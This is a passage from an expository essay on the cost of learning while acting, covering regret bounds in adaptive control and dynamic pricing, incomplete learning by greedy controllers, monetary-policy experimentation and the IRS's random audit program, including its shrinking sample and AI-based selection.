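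Ignorance can do harm even when acting carries no penalty. In another example from Vignola and colleagues, the action disturbs one variable and has a small effect θ on a second. If θ is zero, the best policy is to do nothing, and a controller that does nothing learns nothing about θ. If θ is slightly above or below zero, the best policy is a small action whose direction depends on the sign of θ. They prove that no method can keep regret below order √T for every θ between −0.05 and 0.05, even if acting carries no penalty.

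The condition fails only at θ = 0, but excluding that system doesn't produce a single log² guarantee for all the others. Each has its own, with a constant C that grows without limit as θ approaches zero. So a controller may satisfy the condition and still learn very slowly if its system is close to one that doesn't. The lower bound is of little use for runs of ordinary length. With free action it is 0.00036√T − 2.4, which is below zero until about 44 million periods.

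### When the goal changes

Vignola and colleagues compare systems with and without a penalty on action, but they don't follow a controller whose objective changes from one to the other. Their example still implies that after such a change, ignorance that was harmless to the controller can hurt its performance.

Suppose a system has a = 1 and b = 2, but the controller's model has a = 0.5 and b = 1. With no penalty on acting, the controller's rule is still optimal. If the penalty rises to r = 1 while the system stays the same, the controller computes a new rule from its wrong model, u = −0.27x, when the best rule is u = −0.41x. With a noise variance of 1, keeping this rule gives an average cost of 1.37 per period, against a minimum of 1.21.

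A new target can have a worse effect. Suppose the heated room's controller uses estimated effects of −1 for weather and −2 for heating, which also fitted the original log. It has always set the heating to −d/2 and kept the room exactly on target. The occupants then ask for the room to be 3 degrees warmer. Because the controller's estimate implies that heating cools the room, it reduces the heating by 1.5 units, and the room gets 3 degrees colder.

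The controller could correct this mistake quickly, because its log now contains results from two different rules, which together are enough to identify both effects. The same is true after the change in price if the controller has kept its old records. The lasting damage is therefore small unless the first mistake is irreversible. But if the controller has discarded its old data, or the data are out of date, it has to learn a and b from scratch under the new objective, with a cumulative loss that grows as √T.

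### A price the seller already knows

Old records are similarly valuable in pricing. In *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model*, Keskin and Zeevi (2014) consider a seller whose average demand at price p is α + βp, with α and β unknown. The price that maximizes revenue is −α/(2β).

In one of their examples, α = 1.1 and β = −0.5, so the best price is 1.1 and demand at that price is 0.55. A demand curve with α = 1.65 and β = −1 would give the same demand at a price of 1.1, but its best price is 0.825. A seller who always charges 1.1 can't tell these curves apart. To learn more, the seller has to charge other prices and lose revenue.

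Keskin and Zeevi prove that this loss is at least of order √T. Let E be the sum of the squared distances between the prices charged so far and the best price. Lost revenue is proportional to E, but so is the information the seller has gained about the best price, so a seller who has lost little revenue also knows little. With information E, the expected squared error of the next price is at least about 1/E, again leaving out constants. E therefore grows by at least about 1/E per period and reaches at least about √(2T) after T periods.

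They also describe pricing methods that achieve this rate, apart from a logarithmic factor. One method keeps each price at least a minimum distance from the average of past prices, and that distance shrinks as t^(−1/4). Its square shrinks as 1/√t, like the variance of the probes in Mania and colleagues' method. Another method charges each of two fixed test prices about √T times, or about 1,000 times in a million periods.

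In simulations by Keskin and Zeevi, a seller's loss grew faster when the seller experimented with prices too much or too little. They varied how fast the required spread of prices, measured as a sum of squared deviations, grew over time. When the spread grew as √t, the loss grew as √T, and when the spread grew as t^(3/4), the loss grew as T^0.70. When the spread grew only as log t, the loss grew as T^0.80 because the seller learned too slowly. A seller who never experiments can settle permanently on a wrong price, a failure known as incomplete learning.

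The loss grows much more slowly if the seller already knows the average demand at one price. Suppose a seller knows from years of charging 1 that demand at that price is 0.6. At a price of 1.1, demand would then be 0.55 if the demand curve has a slope of −0.5, and 0.5 if the slope is −1. The seller can therefore learn the slope without departing from the best price. Keskin and Zeevi prove that the lowest achievable loss is then of order log T. They exclude the case in which the old price is already the best one, because the seller would have to stop learning in order to earn the most.

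Keskin and Zeevi had in mind lenders, who often keep the same interest rate for long periods and so learn how customers respond to it. They argue that the remaining uncertainty is negligible if the rate has been in use long enough. A lender that has used one rate for longer has more data, but much of it is older, so the argument is plausible only if customers haven't changed in the meantime.

### Systems that keep changing

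Keskin and Zeevi, in *Chasing Demand*, let α and β change over time but limit the total change, measured as a sum of squared movements, to a budget B. The loss is then at least of order B^(1/3)T^(2/3), whatever the seller does. With B = 1 and constants left out, that is 10,000 over a million periods, ten times √T.

The worst changes are small. Over a million periods, demand could shift 100 times by about 0.1 each time. For each shift, the seller can either run enough price tests to notice it, at a cost of about 100, or miss it and lose about 100 by charging an outdated price. Either way, the seller loses about 10,000 in total. Keskin and Zeevi report that Besbes, Gur and Zeevi found the same T^(2/3) rate in a more general problem that doesn't assume a straight demand curve.

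Old observations therefore become outdated, and a good method has to discard them at the right rate. One of Keskin and Zeevi's methods charges two test prices at regular intervals and estimates demand only from recent tests. When set to test most often over a million periods, it runs two tests in every 200 periods and ignores any test more than 40,000 periods old. It achieves the T^(2/3) rate without requiring B to be known. The tests follow a fixed schedule rather than a random one, which is safe in this model because random shocks to demand don't depend on the date.

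Large, sudden changes are easier to handle than gradual ones. If every change exceeds a known minimum size, the seller can run a short batch of tests about every √T periods, compare the results with earlier batches, and discard all old data when demand has clearly changed. Keskin and Zeevi prove that the loss is then at most of order √T log T. The guarantee gets weaker as the minimum size shrinks, because smaller changes take more tests to detect.

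In all these cases the cost per period still falls over time, because the total amount of change is limited. If a system keeps drifting at a steady rate, the budget B grows in proportion to T, and Keskin and Zeevi's formula then implies a loss proportional to T. The calculation from the square-root law suggests the same. Suppose an unknown effect drifts at random, with variance v per period, and the controller uses only its last n periods of data. Its loss per period is roughly

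s + 1/(sn) + vn,

where the terms are the cost of the probes, the error from having limited data and the error from using old data. If v is one in a million, the best choice is n = 10,000 and s = 0.01. Each term is then 0.01, so the controller loses 0.03 per period for as long as it runs. Over a million periods this comes to 30,000, compared with 2,000 in a system that stays the same.

The loss per period is proportional to the cube root of the drift variance v, so making the variance a thousand times smaller would make the loss only ten times smaller. Even a controller that learns everything it needs from ordinary operation, without probes, would lose about 1/n + vn per period, which is at best 0.002 with the original drift.

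## Why a controller may experiment too little

A controller that could easily absorb the losses from exploring may still not explore. Suppose a seller knows that its sales at price p average either 12 − 2p (the steep curve) or 6 − 0.5p (the flat curve), with random noise around the average, but doesn't know which curve is right. The best price is 3 on the steep curve and 6 on the flat one, and revenue at the best price averages 18 per period on either curve.

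The seller gives the steep curve a probability of one third. Weighting each curve by its probability gives expected sales of 8 − p and expected revenue of 8p − p², which is highest at a price of 4. But both curves predict average sales of 4 at that price, so sales there don't help the seller tell which curve is right. The probability stays at one third, and the seller keeps charging 4 indefinitely, for an average revenue of 16.

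A test would be cheap. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the seller could charge 5 for ten periods. Sales would average about 2 on the steep curve or 3.5 on the flat one, a difference of nearly five standard errors. The test would reduce expected revenue by 10, but the seller would then earn 2 more per period and recover the cost in five periods. A seller who always charges the price expected to earn the most today would never run this test.

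### Sellers who get stuck

In *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) call a price uninformative if the possible demand curves predict the same sales at that price. They study a myopic Bayesian seller, who updates the probabilities of the demand curves after every customer and then charges the price with the highest expected revenue from the next customer.

In one example from Harrison and colleagues, each customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p, where p is the price. The best prices under the two curves are 0.78 and 1.33, and the curves cross at a price of 1, where both predict the same chance of a sale. The seller initially gives the flatter curve a probability of one half, and charges exactly 1 only when that probability is two thirds. Harrison and colleagues prove that when both curves are straight, the probability can approach two thirds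 but never cross it. If the flatter curve is right, its probability therefore always levels off at two thirds instead of rising to 1. If the steeper curve is right, their formula gives a 50% chance that the same thing happens. After 500 customers, the seller has lost, on average, as much as an informed seller would earn from about 27 customers, and the loss keeps growing in proportion to the number of customers.

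Either of two simple changes fixes this. If the seller never charges a price within 0.2 of the uninformative one, the total loss levels off at about 7 customers' worth of revenue. If the seller instead charges a test price of 0.5 whenever the belief gets close to two thirds, the loss over 2,000 customers is about 4. Using the uninformative price of 1 as the test price raised the loss to more than 110. The loss can stay bounded, instead of growing as √T, because there are only two possible curves.

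Some myopic sellers avoid getting stuck at an uninformative price. With one pair of S-shaped demand curves, the seller's preferred price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as the seller's belief changes. The jump skips the uninformative price of 0.95, so the seller soon learns which curve is right.

A seller who values future revenue less than present revenue may never find out which price is better, even if the seller follows the best possible policy. Rothschild (1974) showed this in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, which compares a seller choosing between prices to a gambler choosing between two slot machines with unknown odds. After some bad luck with the better price, trying it again may cost more than the seller expects to gain, so the seller stops learning about it. As Harrison and colleagues recount, McLennan (1984) showed that this can also happen when the seller can charge any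 price in a range.

In the example with the steep and flat curves, whether a test is worthwhile can depend on the seller's patience. A small test at a price of 4 + δ reduces expected revenue by δ². If the noise has variance σ², acting on the result raises expected revenue in every later period by about δ²/σ². With a standard deviation of 1, the test pays for itself in one period, but with a standard deviation of 10, it takes 100 periods. A seller who discounts revenue by 10% per period values a permanent gain of 1 per period at only 9, so the noisier test returns 9% of its cost and the seller does better to keep charging 4.

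Organizations can have other reasons to experiment too little. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) notes that the current user bears the risk of an experiment while most of the benefit goes to later users. Exploration also makes a system more complicated, so it needs engineering support and backing within the organization.

### Estimates that confirm themselves

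Certainty equivalence would have helped the seller with two possible curves. The seller would act as if the flat curve were true, because it is more likely, and charge 6. Sales would then be either about 3 units or almost none, so the seller would quickly learn which curve was true.

Certainty equivalence is riskier when more curves are possible. Suppose the seller allows for any straight line, and early sales happen to fit 8 − p. The best price on that line is 4, with predicted sales of 4. If either the steep or the flat curve is right, the seller will charge 4, sell about 4, and see no reason to change the estimate.

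Slivkins and colleagues call such a line a decoy, meaning a wrong model whose recommended action is not the best one but produces the result the model predicts. They consider controllers that never explore deliberately and have a finite list of possible models. If the list contains a decoy, then with some starting data the controller has a positive, though possibly tiny, chance of getting stuck forever. If there is no decoy, the loss grows only as log T. They find that decoys are normal in most standard problems where circumstances don't vary.

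Keskin and Zeevi (2018), in *On incomplete learning and certainty-equivalence control*, prove a similar result for a controller with one unknown parameter, whose estimate can settle permanently on a wrong value. The controller may avoid this if the true parameter moves away from the uninformative value fast enough. Limiting how much past data the controller uses also improves its accuracy, even when the parameter is constant. A likely reason is that estimates based on less data fluctuate more, which makes the actions vary more.

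A more direct cure is controlled variance pricing, which den Boer and Zwart (2014) propose in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing*. The seller charges the certainty-equivalent price unless this would make the variance of all prices so far fall below ctᵅ⁻¹, where t is the number of periods and c and α are constants. In that case, the seller picks the best-looking price outside a "taboo interval" around the average past price, which extends on each side by

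√(c[(t + 1)ᵅ − tᵅ](t + 1)/t).

With c = 1, α = ½ and an average past price of 4, the interval narrows from 3.78–4.22 after 100 periods to 3.93–4.07 after 10,000. A larger α increases both learning and lost revenue. For linear demand curves with constant noise, α = ½ keeps lost revenue to order √T log T, close to the √T law.

Den Boer and Zwart note that not knowing which curve is correct can be harmless here too, since a seller who wanted to sell exactly 4 units, rather than earn the most, would be right to charge 4 on either curve.

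A controller with several levers can get stuck in a simpler way, by never trying one of them. *Exploration-exploitation trade-off for continuous-time episodic reinforcement learning with linear-convex models* (Szpruch, Treetanthiploet and Zhang, 2021) describes a controller with two levers that starts out believing the second has no effect. It therefore never uses that lever and never finds out otherwise. If the levers are equally strong and the penalty for using each is the square of its setting, the controller incurs twice the necessary penalty for the same result. A tax agency that audits only the returns it already suspects has a similar problem. The paper's remedy is to set aside separate periods for exploration.

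### When a small experiment looks worthless

An organization unsure about exploration might start with a very small budget to see whether it helps. A 1984 theorem by Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz suggests that this trial could be misleading. Let θ be the amount of information a decision-maker gets and V(θ) the expected payoff from using it, before subtracting its cost. Under certain conditions, the slope of V at θ = 0 is zero, so the first small amount of information has no marginal value. If more information is useful, its marginal value must therefore rise over some range.

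In *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, Chade and Schlee (2001) explain the two main conditions. The probabilities of the possible signals must change smoothly as θ rises from zero, and a little information must change the best action only slightly. Radner and Stiglitz also assumed finitely many states and signals, but Chade and Schlee show that this assumption is not essential.

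The seller at a price of 4 meets these conditions. When the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a deviation of δ brings in about δ² in each later period, and the slope of δ² at zero is zero. The deviation also loses δ² in revenue, so without other costs even a tiny test is worthwhile for a patient seller. But suppose each unit of deviation also costs 2 in customer complaints, and the seller will be in business for 20 more periods. The net gain is then about 20δ² − δ² − 2δ. A deviation of 0.05 loses about 0.05, while a deviation of 0.2 gains about 0.36. A seller who tried only the smaller test would wrongly conclude that testing always loses money.

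The effect is stronger when there are only a few possible actions. Suppose the seller must print a price of either 3 or 6 in a catalogue. If the steep curve has a probability of one third, 3 is the better choice, and it stays better unless that probability falls below 20%. A test that can only move the probability to 25% or 40% is worth nothing on its own, because the seller would print 3 either way. Several such tests together could change the decision.

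A little information can still be valuable to someone who is exactly undecided between two actions, or if it comes as a small chance of a decisive answer, because a 1% chance of learning the truth is worth 1% of knowing it. Whitmeyer (2024) builds on this kind of mixing in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measuring information by how far it is expected to move beliefs. The paper proves that if the decision-maker gets the most useful information of a given amount, even the first small amount has positive marginal value. If the information comes in the least useful form, the first small amount is almost always worthless. A controller with a small exploration budget may therefore do better to run a few decisive experiments than many faint ones.

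### Caution and probing

Engineers call the problem of steering a system while learning about it dual control. The control theorist Feldbaum pointed out that an action can have a dual effect, because it moves the system and also changes how much the controller will know later. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information in the Control of Uncertain Systems*, split the expected loss from an action into three terms. The first is the loss if all estimates were exact. The caution term is the loss due to present uncertainty, and it often grows with the size of the action. The probing term is the loss due to uncertainty that will remain when the controller makes later decisions, and a larger action can reduce it.

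Their example is a two-period version of a problem like the heated room, in which the controller doesn't know the strength b of its lever. In one case its best estimate of b is zero, and the lever is equally likely to push in either direction. Under certainty equivalence the controller does nothing, as it does under three more sophisticated methods, two of which were meant to allow for learning. Doing nothing in the first period teaches it nothing about b, so it does nothing in the second period too, and the average cost was 24.10. Bar-Shalom and Tse's method, which accounts for the value of probing, moved the lever and reduced the average cost to 18.70. The best possible first action would have reduced it to 17.60.

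In most of Bar-Shalom and Tse's other cases, caution mattered more than probing. In one, certainty equivalence gave a first action of 5.30, more than twice the best value of 2.46, and a cost of 17.18, against a minimum of 12.50. A method that allowed for present uncertainty but ignored future learning had a cost of 12.53, slightly less than the 12.65 of their own method. They attribute this partly to the short horizon and partly to accidental learning, since even a cautious action revealed something about b. Probing is thus most valuable when a controller would otherwise hardly act.

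### Experimenting with monetary policy

Central banks have reason to be cautious because their experiments affect whole economies. The economist Robert Lucas thought large social experiments were best admired from a distance. Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, has argued that nobody should run policy experiments on a real economy just to improve statistical estimates.

*Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation* (Cogley, Colacito and Sargent, 2005; a draft of an article published in 2007) calculates what a central bank would lose by following this advice. The bank has two models of the US economy. In one, associated with Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow, the bank can reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. In the other, associated with Lucas, only unexpected inflation affects unemployment, so the bank should aim for zero inflation. Both models fit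 US data from 1948 to 1963 about equally well.

Cogley and colleagues compared a bank that experiments optimally with one that updates its beliefs but chooses each policy as if it would never learn anything more. The two banks' expected losses were so close that their graphs were indistinguishable. Deliberate experiments shortened the typical time needed to learn the truth by about two years, or 10%. The table gives the median number of quarters until the bank's belief is within one percentage point of the truth, starting from normal unemployment.

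| Does the trade-off exist? | Initial probability that it does | Bank that experiments | Bank that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1% | 247 | 267 |
| Yes | 50% | 39 | 45 |
| No | 50% | 87 | 93 |
| No | 99% | 97 | 107 |

The longest wait, more than 60 years, is for a bank that wrongly believes there is almost certainly no trade-off. That bank keeps inflation close to zero, so its own policy produces little evidence and it has to rely on random shocks. A bank that believes in the trade-off keeps changing inflation in response to unemployment, and learns from the results. Experiments also became more valuable when Cogley and colleagues gave inflation ten times as much weight in the bank's objective, because a bank that dislikes inflation varies it less. (With a much larger weight, the benefit shrank again.)

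These results only partly support Blinder and Lucas. The passive bank does almost as well as one that experiments because shocks and its own reactions keep generating evidence, and the model assumes that shocks stay as large as they were before 1963. The bank also knows that one of two precisely specified models is right. Cogley and colleagues acknowledge that if a real bank's doubts are broader, their analysis substantially understates the difficulty of learning. But broader doubts also make good experiments harder to design, and they note that many badly designed experiments would be worse than none.

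### Learning from varied circumstances

A greedy controller, which always takes the action that looks best, may learn all it needs by accident if circumstances vary enough. The passive bank's success is an example.

Suppose the seller's demand is 2 units higher on sunny days and 2 units lower on rainy days, whatever the price. If the seller gives the steep curve a probability of one third, the price that looks best is now 5 on sunny days and 3 on rainy days. The steep and flat curves differ by 1.5 units at both prices, so the seller soon learns which curve is right without running any tests.

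In *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017) study a controller that chooses between two options for each person in a series, such as two treatments for patients. Each treatment's effect is a weighted sum of the patient's features, with unknown weights. They prove that a greedy controller, which always picks the treatment that looks best so far, has a loss that grows only as log T, where T is the number of patients. This is the best possible rate, and it holds under a condition called covariate diversity. The condition requires that if any flat boundary through the origin divides the patients into two groups, the features within each group still vary in every direction. The paper also cites a study by Bietti and others in which a greedy method beat a wide range of exploring methods on more than 400 of 524 datasets.

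Covariate diversity is a strong condition because it implies that, whatever the controller currently believes, each treatment looks best for at least a fixed share of patients. If early bad luck could make a treatment look worse for everyone, the controller might drop it and never discover the mistake. With more than two treatments, Bastani and colleagues can guarantee only that the greedy controller has some chance of success.

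The result also depends on the assumed form of the effects. Each treatment goes only to patients it seems to suit, so the data lack overlap, and the controller has to extrapolate to everyone else. Slivkins and colleagues find that if the controller assumes only that similar people respond similarly, greedy learning fails in almost all cases. The seller has a related problem if they don't know the effect of the weather. Sales of 4 on both sunny and rainy days would fit either the steep curve with a weather effect of 2 units or the flat curve with a weather effect of half a unit. Because the price changes exactly with the weather, the seller can't separate the effect of one from the effect of the other, much like the analyst of the heated room.

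A dominant controller may also remove the variety that greedy learning needs. Bastani and colleagues assume that patients keep arriving from the same distribution, whatever the controller has done before. But a platform can influence what its users like, and a lender's rates affect who applies. Suppose the seller moved some advertising from sunny days to rainy ones, so that demand returned to its original level in all weather. The price would go back to 4, and if the seller had not yet identified the right curve, learning would stop. Controllers often have good reasons to smooth out such differences, as a central bank does when it keeps inflation steady.

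A controller can at least check whether it is experimenting too little. Bastani and colleagues' Greedy-First method starts without exploring and regularly tests whether the data on each option vary enough for its estimates to improve at the expected rate. If they don't, it switches to a standard method that explores. In their simulations, Greedy-First outperformed methods that explore from the start, even when covariate diversity didn't hold.

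## Random tax audits in the United States

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits some taxpayers at random so that it also learns about returns it has no reason to suspect. These audits are probes, because the IRS could expect to collect more by spending the same hours on suspicious returns.

Most IRS audits are operational, meant to collect unpaid tax. A formula called the Discriminant Function scores each return, and a high score makes an audit more likely. Examiners then usually check only specific items. For the National Research Program, the IRS instead groups returns by reported income and claimed tax credits, picks returns at random within each group, and has examiners check them almost line by line. It weights each return based on its chance of selection, as in the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, so the results represent all taxpayers.

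The IRS uses the random audits to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time, and to fit the formula that selects returns for operational audits. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) explain in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* that the IRS doesn't use operational audits to fit the formula or to estimate how much income individuals misreport. The IRS picks returns for operational audits because they look suspicious, so the results don't show how common errors are on other returns. A formula fitted to those results would also be based on little evidence about the kinds of return that earlier formulas didn't select.

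Random audits also reveal errors that a search for unpaid tax would tend to miss. In *Tax Gap* (2024), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, analyzed random audits of returns from 2014 and 2015. It found that about 65% of people with income from their own unincorporated business underreported it, by roughly $13,500 on average, while 7.5% overreported it, by about $3,500. Among taxpayers who had reported a loss or no income, about 37% turned out to have income.

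### One set of audits for two purposes

Henderson and colleagues, a team of university researchers and IRS staff, studied whether a single set of audits could both raise revenue and measure the tax gap. They tested several methods of choosing which returns to audit, using data from random audits of returns from 2006 to 2014. Because examiners had already audited all these returns, the researchers knew what auditing any subset of them would have found.

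Each year, a method could choose 600 returns to audit from more than 10,000. It used a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict how much extra tax each audit would find, based on 500 pieces of information from the return. Audit results arrived late, so choices for 2008 could use only results from 2006, and every method had to choose at random in the first two years. The researchers ran each method 20 times, each time on a different random 80% of the returns.

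The simplest method, greedy selection, audits the 600 returns with the highest predicted unpaid tax. It then estimates the average unpaid tax by applying its model to all the returns. A mixed method does the same but chooses a tenth of its audits at random.

Henderson and colleagues' own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, gives every return some chance of an audit and suspicious returns a much larger one. It first converts each predicted amount r into a score between 0 and 1:

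score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(r − κ))),

where κ is the 600th-highest prediction and α determines how strongly the method favors suspicious returns. Suppose κ is $10,000 and amounts are in thousands of dollars. With α = 0.5, a return with a prediction of $2,000 scores 0.02 and one with a prediction of $14,000 scores 0.88. With α = 0.1, the scores are much closer together, at 0.31 and 0.60.

The method next sorts the returns into bins with similar scores. For each audit, it draws a bin with probability proportional to the bin's average score, then picks a return at random from that bin. It can also set aside a few audits for the very highest predictions. If the bins hold 8,000, 1,400 and 600 returns, with average scores of 0.04, 0.20 and 0.56, the chances of drawing them are 5%, 25% and 70%. The 600 audits would then include about 30 returns from the low bin, 150 from the middle and 420 from the top.

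Weighting the results by these known chances would give the IRS an unbiased estimate of the total, but the weights would be very unequal. Finding $10,000 of unpaid tax on a return in the low bin would add about $2.7 million to the estimate, compared with about $14,000 for a return in the top bin and $167,000 in a purely random sample of 600. A few unusual returns from the low bin can therefore change the estimate a great deal. Setting a minimum chance for each bin limits this problem but reduces revenue.

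In the results table, bias is the average error of the estimate over the 20 runs, and spread is the estimate's standard deviation, both as a percentage of the true value.

| Method | Revenue | Bias | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | $12.7M | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Greedy selection | $43.6M | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Mixed, estimate from the model | $41.3M | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Mixed, estimate from random audits only | $41.3M | 4.3% | 37.4% |
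| Adaptive Bin Sampling, highest revenue | $41.5M | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, less spread | $40.5M | 0.6% | 24.5% |

Over nine years with 600 audits each, greedy selection collected about $8,100 per audit and random selection about $2,400. Adaptive Bin Sampling collected up to 95% as much as greedy selection, a difference within the margin of error. In this test, keeping the sample usable for measurement reduced revenue little or not at all.

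Greedy selection did well partly because it explored by accident, as in the cases Bastani and colleagues studied. Its model made mistakes, the returns changed from year to year, and many of its choices resembled random ones. Henderson and colleagues warn that greedy selection might not explore enough with a larger budget and population. It also started with two years of random audits, which an agency that never explored wouldn't have.

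An "optimistic" method, which favors returns whose predictions are uncertain, audited more high-income people than greedy selection did but raised no more money. Predictions for the rich may be uncertain because there are few of them to learn from, or because the amounts they underreport vary widely. More audits would reduce only the first kind of uncertainty, and the method couldn't distinguish between the two.

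Adaptive Bin Sampling's estimates are unbiased in principle, but they were often further from the truth than the biased ones. Combining bias and spread (as the square root of the sum of their squares) gives a typical error of 31% for Adaptive Bin Sampling at its highest-revenue setting, 19% for greedy selection and 10% for the mixed method with a model. Averaging over several years would help Adaptive Bin Sampling, because random errors tend to cancel out while a constant bias remains. If errors in different years are independent, it would become more accurate than greedy selection after four years and more accurate than the mixed method after about 25.

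The better argument for an unbiased method is that an agency can rely on it without knowing the true figure. Henderson and colleagues could measure the mixed method's bias only because they had a large random sample to compare it with. An agency without such a sample wouldn't know whether the method's bias was 6% or 30%, but it could calculate the spread of an unbiased estimate from its own audits. Federal guidance from 2018 also required certain estimates of improper payments to be statistically valid, and Henderson and colleagues think that estimates with no guarantee against bias are unacceptable for many public purposes. They suggest that Adaptive Bin Sampling could become more precise by reusing results from earlier years, as the model-based estimates already do.

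### The burden on compliant taxpayers

Random selection also wasted more people's time. In Henderson and colleagues' test, 53.1% of random audits (about 319 of 600 a year) found less than $200 of unpaid tax, compared with 36.5% (about 219) under greedy selection and 37.6% (about 226) under Adaptive Bin Sampling's highest-revenue setting.

The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an office within the IRS that represents taxpayers' interests, wants the government to compensate people whose random audits change nothing. Its *Compensate Taxpayers for “No Change” National Research Program Audits* (2024) calls the people selected "guinea pigs". Even if their returns were correct, they have to gather documents, often pay a tax professional to represent them, and worry about the outcome.

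It also wants Congress to consider waiving any tax, interest and penalties that result from a random audit, except in cases of fraud. This would cost some revenue but might improve the data, because people who don't expect a bill may be more open with the examiner.

Complaints about this burden once helped to end the random audits. In 1995 a congressional committee held a hearing on the Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program, which ran the audits at the time. The House Budget Committee then proposed a tax credit of up to $3,000 for the expenses of people selected, but the proposal failed, and political pressure led the IRS to stop the audits. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, the IRS restarted them about a decade later under their present name.

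In the meantime, the IRS could not update its formulas for selecting returns to audit. The Taxpayer Advocate Service thinks the outdated formulas probably led to more audits of compliant taxpayers and less revenue. If so, sparing some compliant taxpayers from random audits caused others to go through needless operational audits.

### A shrinking sample

The revived program was large at first. GAO gives its approximate size for each tax year:

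| Tax year | Returns in the sample | Design |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 | First sample of the new program |
| 2006 | 12,800 | IRS begins combining three years of results |
| 2015 | 14,200 | Little change in method |
| 2016 | 3,400 | Only returns needed to estimate improper payments |
| 2017 and 2018 | 4,000 a year | New minimum sample size |
| 2019 | 8,000 | Half by the old method, half with AI models |
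| 2020 | 1,500 | AI models only |
| 2021 | 4,000 | AI models only |

The drop in the annual sample after 2001 was mostly a change of schedule. Accounting Today's *IRS to kick off compliance study* reported that the IRS planned to examine about 13,000 returns a year and combine the results over rolling three-year periods. Three years at 12,800 returns each total 38,400, not far below the original 45,000. The 2016 cut was a real loss of information, and the IRS attributes that cut to declining resources.

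The figure for 2021 overstates how much random exploration remains, because only 1,500 of the audits sample the whole population of returns. AI models first score each return by its risk of error and the amount of tax at stake. For those 1,500 audits, the IRS then groups returns by how much they might reveal about new or rarely seen kinds of error and picks at random within each group, so every return has a chance of selection. The other 2,500 audits go to returns likely to produce a large tax change. The 1,500 audits are one-thirtieth of the number in 2001, and three years of them total 4,500, one-tenth of the original sample.

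Better targeting may make each audit more informative, but it can't fully make up for having fewer audits. IRS officials told GAO that the smaller sample would make the overall tax gap estimate less certain. Coverage of some groups has also fallen sharply. The program used to audit more than 2,500 returns a year that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers, but the redesigned sample includes fewer than 500.

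The IRS is looking for ways to fill such gaps with operational audits, but that could bring selection bias back into the estimates.

The IRS also committed to the new method before it knew how well the method worked. In 2019 it used both the old and new methods, which allowed a direct comparison. It then dropped the old method without waiting for the full results, which officials expected in late 2024 or soon after. According to the web page that tracks the recommendations in GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), the IRS did not write a plan for evaluating the new method until October 2024.

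### What examiners miss

A random audit can still fail to find unpaid tax. Random selection makes the audited returns representative of the population, but it doesn't help examiners find hidden income. The heated room would have the same problem if its thermometer showed only half of every temperature change. Random changes to the heating would then give an estimated effect of one degree per unit instead of two, and nothing in the data would reveal the error.

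The IRS tries to correct for this with detection-controlled estimation, which compares examiners with one another. Suppose one examiner finds an average of $1,000 in unpaid tax per return and another finds $2,000 on similar returns. The method attributes the difference to skill and doubles the first examiner's results. More generally, it estimates what a hypothetical best examiner would have found on every return.

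For 2014 to 2016, this adjustment raises the estimate of tax lost each year to underreporting by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion. For people with their own unincorporated businesses, the estimate more than doubles, from $34 billion to $80 billion. Nearly half of the estimated $278 billion therefore comes from the adjustment rather than from underreporting that examiners found.

IRS officials told GAO that they don't know whether the adjustment makes the total too high or too low. The total leaves out any evasion that every examiner misses, but it could be too high if the examiners who report the most unpaid tax are sometimes wrong, because the method extends their mistakes to everyone else's results. The adjustment is hard to check directly because, according to the officials, the IRS can't audit the same taxpayer twice.

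A small pilot gives some reason to think that well-hidden evasion escapes the method. The IRS asked both its specialists in very wealthy taxpayers and its usual research examiners to review a sample of returns with incomes above $30 million. The two groups generally flagged different potential problems. If the usual examiners all miss what the specialists look for, comparing them with each other won't reveal it. However, these initial results covered potential problems, not confirmed amounts of unpaid tax.

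The smaller sample also weakens this correction. The method generally requires each examiner it compares to have audited at least 15 returns with the same type of income, and fewer examiners will reach that number when the program covers only 4,000 returns.

Requiring third parties to report more income may expose more hidden income than choosing audits at random. People misreport about 55% of income that nobody else reports to the IRS, but only about 1% of income such as wages, which employers report and withhold tax from.

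Estimates of deliberate evasion are even less certain. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) puts annual losses from tax fraud at between $116 billion and $304 billion, using simulations that include undetected fraud and activity in the shadow economy.

### The program after the staff cuts

Random audits compete with operational ones for examiners, who have become much scarcer. The IRS had 27,217 examination and collection employees at the end of fiscal 2024 but 17,517 in January 2026, according to a Treasury inspector general's report described in the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says*. The IRS started 30% fewer audits of individuals in fiscal 2025 than in fiscal 2024. Revenue from all audits fell from $10 billion to $6.5 billion, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*, although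 some of the lost revenue may be recovered as more cases close.

The National Research Program appears to have survived these cuts. In August 2025, IRS officials completed a memo on its annual sampling method. The memo says they should check the AI models' performance every year, but in May 2025 they had told GAO that work on a process for validating the models was on hold because of other priorities. They were also developing a new way to estimate what examiners miss, and planned to use it in a tax gap publication in summer 2026.

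The Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* notes that the IRS had scheduled an update to its tax gap estimates for fall 2025, which would have covered tax year 2023. EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026) reports that the update was still missing in mid-November 2026, when the economist Paul Krugman complained that nobody could judge the effect of the staff cuts without it.

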